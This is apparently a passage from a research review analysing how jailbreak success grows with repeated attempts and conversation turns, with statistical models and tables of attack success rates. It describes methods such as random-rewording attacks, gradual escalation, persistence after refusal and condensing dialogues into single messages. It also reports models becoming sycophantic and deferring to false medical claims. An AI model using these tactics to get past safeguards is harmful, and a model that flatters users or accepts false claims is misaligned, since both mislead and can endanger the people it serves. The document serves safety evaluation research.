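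S(N) ≈ S(n) · (n/N)^a

For example, if 40 percent of prompts are left after 100 attempts and a is 0.3, the share left after 1,000 should be 40 × 0.1^0.3, or about 20 percent. Across their experiments, the predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts were off by an average of less than two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simple baseline.

A good forecast supports the beta distribution as a description of the spread over that range. Ranking attacks by their success on one attempt can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random changes to the text did worse than a trained attacker on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. For example, an attack that always works on 20 percent of prompts and never on the others stays at 20 percent however often it is repeated, while one with a 10 percent chance per attempt on every prompt starts lower but reaches 79 percent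 in 15 attempts. If the same crossing appeared in a plot of success against conversation turns, it would be easy to mistake for an attack that weakens the model's resistance as the conversation goes on.

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that the power law is only an approximation. A power law has a constant exponent, but in tests with up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request, the exponent for the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after several hundred. The hazard is the local exponent divided by the number of attempts, k, so it still fell, but more slowly than 1/k.

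Biroli's explanation is that the chances are spread differently across prompts. If the logarithm of p follows a normal distribution, extremely hard prompts are rarer than a beta distribution implies, and the curve steepens as attempts accumulate. Fitted to the first 100 attempts on two Qwen models, this version predicted the share of prompts left at larger numbers of attempts to within about 23 percent on average, while the beta version was typically off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. In both accounts, prompts differ and each one's average chance is constant.

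### When the curve turns exponential

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the share of prompts that have not yet succeeded falls as a power law over repeated attempts. When adversarial text is added to the request, weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct show an additional exponential decline in that share. They describe this as a change from polynomial to exponential growth in attack success, although success cannot exceed 100 percent and the exponential describes how the remaining share shrinks.

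Their explanation again concerns how chances differ. Each request comes with a hidden context, which could be the prompt itself or any other lasting source of variation, and the context fixes the chance of an unsafe reply. Let m be the smallest chance that any context can have. If contexts thin out near m according to a power with exponent a, then

S(k) ≈ constant · (1 − m)^k · k^(−a)

Every context survives k attempts with probability at most (1 − m)^k. Dividing by this factor leaves a spread of chances that reaches down to zero, so the proof can use the earlier derivation. When m is small, the hazard is roughly m + a/k. With m = 0, the hazard keeps falling toward zero, as in the power law. With m = 1 percent and a = 0.3, it is about 4 percent at the tenth attempt and levels off near 1 percent.

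On this account, even the safest requests keep some appreciable chance of an unsafe reply under a strong attack. Halder and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematical model in which possible replies form clusters, some of them unsafe, and adversarial text shifts probability toward the unsafe clusters. A mild shift leaves some requests with almost no chance of an unsafe reply, while a strong one sets a minimum chance for every request. A stronger GPT model still followed a power law under attack. The language model doesn't change between attempts in any of this, so the turn toward an exponential comes from the hardest requests rather than from accumulated pressure.

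The minimum may not be real. A benchmark has a limited number of prompts, one of which must be the hardest. Biroli points out that once the attack has broken nearly all the others, the curve follows that prompt's exponential. In tests on random subsets drawn from 400 prompts, the curves for larger subsets became exponential later, as this explanation predicts. If the attack really had a minimum chance of succeeding on every request, adding prompts would delay that change only up to a point. Distinguishing between the two explanations would take a benchmark much larger than the usual few hundred prompts.

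A lenient judge's false alarms can also set a minimum on every prompt's measured chance of an unsafe reply. Biroli compared two judges on the same replies. The lenient one flagged 4.4 percent as unsafe, but people reviewing a sample agreed with only 14 percent of its flags. The strict one flagged 0.3 percent, and people agreed with 79 percent of its flags. With the lenient judge, the hardest prompt took over after roughly 100 attempts. With the strict judge, it had not taken over after 10,000, and Biroli's model predicted that it would at about 20,000.

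In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B in their original wording, with no attack added. With one reply per request, none succeeded under any of three judging methods. With 100 replies per request, a search for refusal phrases counted at least one success for all 50 requests, and a language model acting as judge did so for 25. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of replies would report success on half of the requests even if every reply were harmless. Nguyen and colleagues infer that a single refusal can conceal unsafe behaviour that appears on repetition. This is plausible, but the language model judge's 50 percent success rate doesn't measure how often it happens.

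### What counts as the same attempt

How much prompts seem to differ in success rate depends on whether the evaluator keeps the wording fixed. Topol repeated identical text, while the Best-of-N attack altered it each time. Suppose half of a prompt's possible wordings succeed 50 percent of the time and the other half never succeed. Ten attempts with one randomly chosen wording have about a 50 percent chance of at least one success, because the wording may be one that never works. Ten attempts with a new randomly chosen wording each time have a 94 percent chance.

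Biroli's experiment separates the two by drawing N altered versions of each request and M replies to each version. If p is the chance for one version, the probability that a prompt survives all N × M replies is

[average of (1 − p)^M over versions]^N

Averaging this over prompts gives the survival of the whole benchmark. When M is 1, only a prompt's average chance matters, so differences between its versions don't affect sorting. When M is large, easy versions soon produce a success, while hard versions may never produce one. Repeating one wording therefore produces more sorting than changing it at random, even with the same prompts and model.

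When an evaluator compares a longer attack with attempts in fresh conversations, the fresh attempts should repeat the same words if the attacker does, or draw new wordings in the same way if the attacker varies them. Otherwise, differences between wordings could look like an effect of the conversation. Neither baseline matches an attacker who chooses each wording after reading the model's refusal, because independent attempts don't adapt to earlier refusals.

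Even with a matching baseline, fresh attempts show only what to expect if history has no effect. In that case, the beta fit to the Phi-3 Mini data predicts that repeating the request within one conversation would give a hazard of 23 percent at the first turn, 5 percent at the fifth and 2 percent at the tenth. A clear departure from these figures would suggest that the conversation has an effect. None of these studies ran the matching conversations, and more fresh attempts would not supply that comparison.

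## Experiments that change the conversation history

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 keep the prompts the same and change what comes before the final request, so the comparison isn't affected by some prompts giving way sooner than others. None is as complete as the crossed design described earlier, and some change the attacker's wording as well as the history.

### Persisting after a refusal

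In *SoK*, a review of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) asked whether such attacks succeed because of the amount of conversation or because of how the attacker organises it. They sent 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench to four models using three methods. In the first, the attacker asked once. In the second, the attacker repeated the request after each refusal with small changes of wording, for up to ten retries. In the third, the attacker began with harmless related topics and escalated gradually over ten turns.

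| Model | Asking once | Persistence | Gradual escalation | Later success among prompts first refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 4.2% |

The last column is calculated from the first two. On Llama-3, asking once succeeded on 34 of 100 prompts, and repeating the request succeeded on 3 of the remaining 66, or 4.5 percent. That 4.5 percent is for all the retries combined, so each retry succeeded about half a percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the first try. The figures are rough because they rest on two to six extra successes per model and assume that the persistent attacker's first message succeeded as often as asking once. But they give no evidence that repeated requests make a model easier to manipulate.

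One explanation is that only hard prompts were left. But if each prompt's chance of success stayed constant, this would require most prompts to succeed either almost always or almost never. By the formula for sorting, a fall in the hazard from 0.34 to 0.045 or less requires a variance of at least 0.295 × 0.66 = 0.195. The maximum variance with a mean of 0.34 is 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.224, which occurs when every prompt either always succeeds or never does. Plainly worded requests may be that extreme. The CoSafe scripts, which also had a first-try success rate of 34 percent but on another model, were much less so, since 44 percent of those that failed at first succeeded within nine more fresh tries.

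The other explanation is that a refusal in the conversation makes the next refusal more likely. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Request, Different Boundary* with 50 cybersecurity requests that could have been legitimate or malicious. They gave each request to eight models, once on its own, once after two fabricated refusals of the same request, and once after two fabricated acceptances. The models complied with 75.3 percent of the requests with no history, 57.8 percent after refusals and 81.0 percent after acceptances. With 50 clearly legitimate requests, they still complied in 397 of 400 cases after refusals, so a refusal in the history mattered mainly when the request was ambiguous.

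A smaller test, with 20 requests and histories of equal length, separated the effect of earlier refusals from that of the topic. The models complied in 67 of 160 cases after refusals, 108 after apparently accepting an unrelated request, and 123 after apparently accepting the same request. Most of the gap therefore comes from whether the earlier replies were refusals, and less from the topic.

A refusal does make the next one more likely, but the effect looks too small to explain why retries so rarely succeeded. Two fabricated refusals cut the odds of compliance by slightly more than half. The same cut would lower Llama-3's success rate per try from 34 percent to 19 percent, but the actual retries succeeded about half a percent of the time. The requests and models were different, and ten real refusals may have a larger effect than two fabricated ones, but hard prompts probably still account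 for most of the drop.

On Llama-3, gradual escalation succeeded on 96 of the 100 prompts, while persistence succeeded on 37. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues take this as evidence that the organisation of a conversation matters more than its length. But the two conversations differ in several ways at once. The persistent attacker's conversation fills up with refusals and the escalating attacker's with cooperative replies, and the escalating attacker also words its messages differently. The later escalating messages might have worked just as well in a new conversation, but the experiment did not test this.

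### The same number of turns in a different order

A second experiment in *SoK* holds the number of turns fixed. It tests seven open models on 50 harmful requests, each preceded by other questions graded by how harmful they are. One schedule goes from mild to harmful questions, another repeats only mild ones, and the third uses questions of all grades in random order.

| Model | Rising order | Mild questions repeated | Random order |
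|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |

Order clearly mattered on Llama-3, where the 36-point gap between the rising and repeated schedules is about four standard errors. It mattered little on Qwen2 and Mistral, partly because success rates near 100 percent left little room for a difference. On ChatGLM the gaps are small enough to be noise. Oddly, on the two Vicuna models, mild repetition did as well as the rising schedule, while random order did far worse than both. The only pattern that held across all seven models is that the rising order never did worse than either alternative.

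The rising schedule also always puts the most harmful question right before the request, which random order does only sometimes. Its advantage on Llama-3 might therefore come from that last question alone. Shuffling the other questions while keeping that one last would show whether it does.

Accumulation alone may also have an effect. The gains that Li, Wulianghai and colleagues report imply that Llama-3 started from a success rate of zero on these requests. If so, the repeated schedule, which used mild questions without escalation, raised the rate to 46 percent, and the rising order added another 36 points.

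The researchers then varied how quickly the questions became more harmful over four steps, and some schedules include a step with no increase in harmfulness. At such a step, the success rate on Llama-3 rose from 4 to 82 percent in one schedule and from 10 to 74 percent in another. On Qwen2, it fell from 90 to 18 percent at the same step of the first of these schedules. Neither result should carry much weight. All seven schedules begin with the same first step, yet the success rate on Mistral after that step ranges from 38 to 80 percent, far more than the chance variation expected with 50 requests. The questions drawn for each schedule may affect the success rate as much as the schedule does.

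Another comparison in *SoK* gave every attacker seven turns and the same number of retries, and varied only how the attacker planned. On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 54 percent with the simplest planning to 82 percent with the most elaborate. On Gemini 3.1 Flash, it rose from 27 to 47 percent. What the attacker wrote therefore made a large difference even when the number of turns stayed the same.

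Gemini 3.1 Flash is also the only recent model in these experiments, and the researchers did not test persistence or order on it. The other models date from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B gave way less often than Llama-3 under gradual escalation, and these experiments do not show how large the gap between escalation and persistence would be on late-2026 models.

### Replaying the end of an attack

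If an attack succeeds at turn 5 because four turns of pressure have weakened the model, its last messages should fail without the earlier ones. Wei, Lee and Erichson tested this in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (October 2026). They removed the earliest user messages from successful attacks and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. For each attack, they looked for the smallest number of final messages that reached the judge's original score, and divided that number by the attack's length.

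For 111 five-turn attacks on Llama-3.3-70B, the average ratio was 0.51, or about two and a half messages out of five. A second attack method, used against Llama-3.1-8B, gave similar ratios of 0.5 to 0.6 for attacks of three or more turns. A two-turn attack can only have a ratio of 0.5 or 1, and the averages for these attacks were 0.73 and 0.68. The second message was therefore enough by itself in 54 and 64 percent of them, respectively. In those cases the attacker seems to have succeeded by finding a better message, without first having to weaken the model's resistance.

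In one example, an attack first reached the top score of 5 at turn 5. In a new conversation, the last message alone scored 4, and the last two together scored 5. Wei and colleagues count only a 5 as success, so this attack needed two messages. Under the rule in *SoK*, where a 4 is enough, it would have needed one.

The ratio is statistically weak because it uses only the shortest replay that worked. A model's replies vary from run to run, so a short replay can succeed by luck, and the longer ones then have no effect on the ratio. Suppose that history made no difference and every replay, from one message to all five, had a 20 percent chance of reaching the original score. The shortest successful replay would average 2.56 messages, giving a ratio of 0.51, the same as the real figure. In a third of the attacks, no replay would succeed, so those attacks would have no ratio.

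Now suppose that history matters a lot. The full five messages reach the original score 90 percent of the time, and any shorter replay only 30 percent. The average ratio would be 0.54. So a ratio of about one half can arise when removing messages changes nothing or when removing a single message cuts the chance of success by two thirds. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that repeated replays would give more robust estimates. With, say, 20 replays at each length, an evaluator could plot the success rate against the number of messages kept, which is much more useful than the length of the shortest successful replay.

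Another problem is that the average includes only successful attacks. The 111 attacks come from 1,500 requests and are those in which the attacker had found an effective message by turn 5. Some of them also succeeded by luck, so even an exact replay of all five messages may fail, which makes the measured history longer or leaves the attack without a ratio. Attacks that failed at turn 5 are excluded, though they would show equally well whether the four earlier turns had changed the model's response to the fifth message. Wei and colleagues point out that the early messages may also have been necessary in another way, because the attacker learned from the replies what to write next.

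The replays establish that the whole conversation is often unnecessary, at least for reproducing a success once. *M2S* condensed whole attack dialogues into single messages, which succeeded 70.6 to 95.9 percent of the time, up to 17.5 percentage points more often than the original dialogues. This suggests that the content matters more than the number of turns.

Wei and colleagues also found that a long history of failed attempts can make later attacks less likely to succeed. Resumed attacks did worse with the complete failed conversation in context than with less of it.

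### Altering the history before a fixed request

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, defend a view much closer to the popular explanation. They describe the model as being in a state that changes with each turn, and argue that many failures happen because this state gradually moves from refusing to complying. Their testing framework, STAR, runs conversations of up to seven turns and produced failures on 74.0 percent of requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 94.5 percent with GPT-4o and 96.1 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash, all models from 2024.

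Those totals don't isolate the effect of conversation history, but the researchers also tested the framework on Llama-3-8B with parts switched off one at a time. The full framework succeeded on 94.0 percent of the JailbreakBench requests. Removing the conversation history, so that the model saw each message by itself, lowered this by 25.5 points, the largest effect of any single change.

Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the failures cannot be attributed to isolated messages. Yet the attack must still have succeeded on about 68 percent of the requests without history, so most of the attack's successes didn't depend on the model seeing earlier turns. The 25.5-point difference also measures more than weakening, because a later message that refers to something said earlier may make no sense without it, and a confused model is likely to give an answer that the judge scores as harmless.

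A more direct test held the final request fixed and changed the history before it. Reordering the earlier passages or cutting each to 30 or 50 percent of its length lowered compliance. Inserting a refusal anywhere also lowered compliance, most strongly when the refusal came late or replaced the first passage. This agrees with what Yang and colleagues found using fabricated refusals.

Compliance was lower when only the last two passages were kept than when only the last one was. This is hard to reconcile with steady accumulation, because if every additional turn brought the model closer to complying, two passages should have worked at least as well as one. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the middle of a conversation acts as noise once the beginning is removed.

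Shuffling a story also makes it less coherent, so compliance may fall partly for that reason, and not only because the gradual approach is lost. And if the test used histories from successful attacks, almost any change might lower compliance, because the originals were chosen because they worked. Replacing a few words with synonyms would be a useful control. If that also lowered compliance, that much of the drop from shuffling would not be due to order or accumulation.

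The researchers also measured internal activity in Llama-3-8B. Earlier work had found that refusals correspond to a particular direction in a model's internal activity, so the strength of activity along that direction is a rough gauge of how close the model is to refusing. In the last layer, the reading was 2.35 for the plain harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of the STAR conversation, 0.08 after the second and −0.0081 after the third. The reading fell at every turn, as the researchers emphasise, but 94 percent of the fall had happened by the end of the first turn, when there was hardly any conversation to accumulate. The wording of the opening message is the obvious candidate for the cause of that early drop. Li, Zhang and colleagues themselves write that safety failure does not require gradual erosion.

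*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) makes a different argument for the effect of history, comparing the models' replies with the messages that prompted them. Models that first refused became much more likely to comply as a simulated user persisted, while a safety classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe. If only the latest message mattered, the researchers reason, the replies should have become safer too. They add that a message can pass the classifier and still pursue a harmful aim indirectly, so the result doesn't show that accumulated context is the only cause. The simulated user may have learned to word its requests indirectly later in the conversation.

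### Harmless text before the request

Putting something harmless before the request tests the effect of length without adding any pressure.

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, varied the conversation history before 60 final requests to nine models. Each request asked for a negative opinion about a class of real institutions, such as which member deserved a particular accusation. The models received each request in three ways: with no earlier turns, after answering a harmless factual question on the same topic, and after a more extreme version of the request designed to make them refuse. Jordan ran ten conversations for every combination and counted compliance only if two judges agreed.

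| Model | Direct | After a harmless exchange | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
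| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The harmless exchange made all nine models more cautious, by 17.8 percentage points overall. If extra turns alone made models easier to manipulate, compliance should have risen. But the experiment covers only one extra turn and one kind of mild request, so length could still matter in longer conversations or with dangerous requests. Jordan doesn't establish why compliance fell. A factual question may lead the model to treat the next one as factual too, and to decline to give an opinion.

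Compared with asking directly, making the larger request first raised compliance on four Claude models, lowered it on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had no clear effect on the other two. Jordan prefers this comparison because it shows what the approach gains over asking directly. But the harmless exchange is the better baseline for separating the effect of the refusal from the effect of an extra turn. Compliance was higher after the larger request than after the harmless exchange on every model. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, almost all of the drop from 24.7 to 1.7 percent also occurred when the first exchange was harmless.

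This result is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that earlier refusals lower compliance, because their models faced the same request again and would have contradicted their earlier answer by complying. Jordan's models faced a smaller request, which they could grant without contradicting themselves. Jordan also interprets the results in terms of consistency with the model's previous reply. The gain did not carry over to requests that the models had refused in public benchmarks. No model complied with those significantly more often than when asked directly, and Claude Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often.

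Yang and colleagues also found that models were more cautious in a longer exchange. On 75 cybersecurity requests, compliance fell from 74.2 percent when they asked directly to 57.2 percent when a dialogue first worked through the task in stages. It fell in six of the eight models and rose in the other two, both versions of GPT-5.6. The final message differed between the two conditions, so its form may explain part of the drop. But the dialogue itself also seems to have played a role, since 54 percent of the replies that changed from compliance to refusal mentioned it, compared with 5 percent of those that continued to comply. The dialogue may have made the purpose of the request easier to see.

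At least one measurement shows hardly any effect. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), a harmless related exchange before a harmful request reduced the share of requests that triggered a refusal signal in the model's internal activity from 93.0 to 89.5 percent. The model's replies might have changed more or less than the signal did.

The conversation history can also get longer without extra turns. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks together with up to 200,000 tokens of padding (a token is a word or part of a word). When the padding was random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 to about 40 percent, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80 to about 10 percent according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to the results section.

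Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but it didn't necessarily do more harm, because at 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano also became less capable, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of its additional refusals had causes other than safety training. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate began to rise only after at least 10,000 tokens, which is longer than many eight-turn conversations. These results suggest that models may become erratic in very long contexts, refusing either more or less often, but they are weak evidence about the difference between turn 2 and turn 8.

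Experiments on sycophancy more often find that context makes models worse. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 users and tested models with and without this context. Models tended to agree with the user more when they had it. The largest increases, such as 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, came with a stored profile of the user. Such a profile is a summary rather than a long exchange, so the content again seems to matter more than the length. But some models also became more agreeable after synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, which is closer to an effect of having any context at all.

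*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) compares how often models go along with false medical claims in single-turn and multi-turn tests. When the user offered no evidence, models went along in 1.99 percent of single-turn trials and 8.69 percent of multi-turn trials. When the user cited several fake sources, the rates were 3.08 and 5.67 percent. The multi-turn rate was therefore 4.4 times the single-turn rate without sources but only 1.8 times with them. Fake sources made models more likely to go along in a single turn but less likely to over several turns, perhaps because the sources gave them something specific to check and reject. This suggests that the number of turns alone does not determine the effect.
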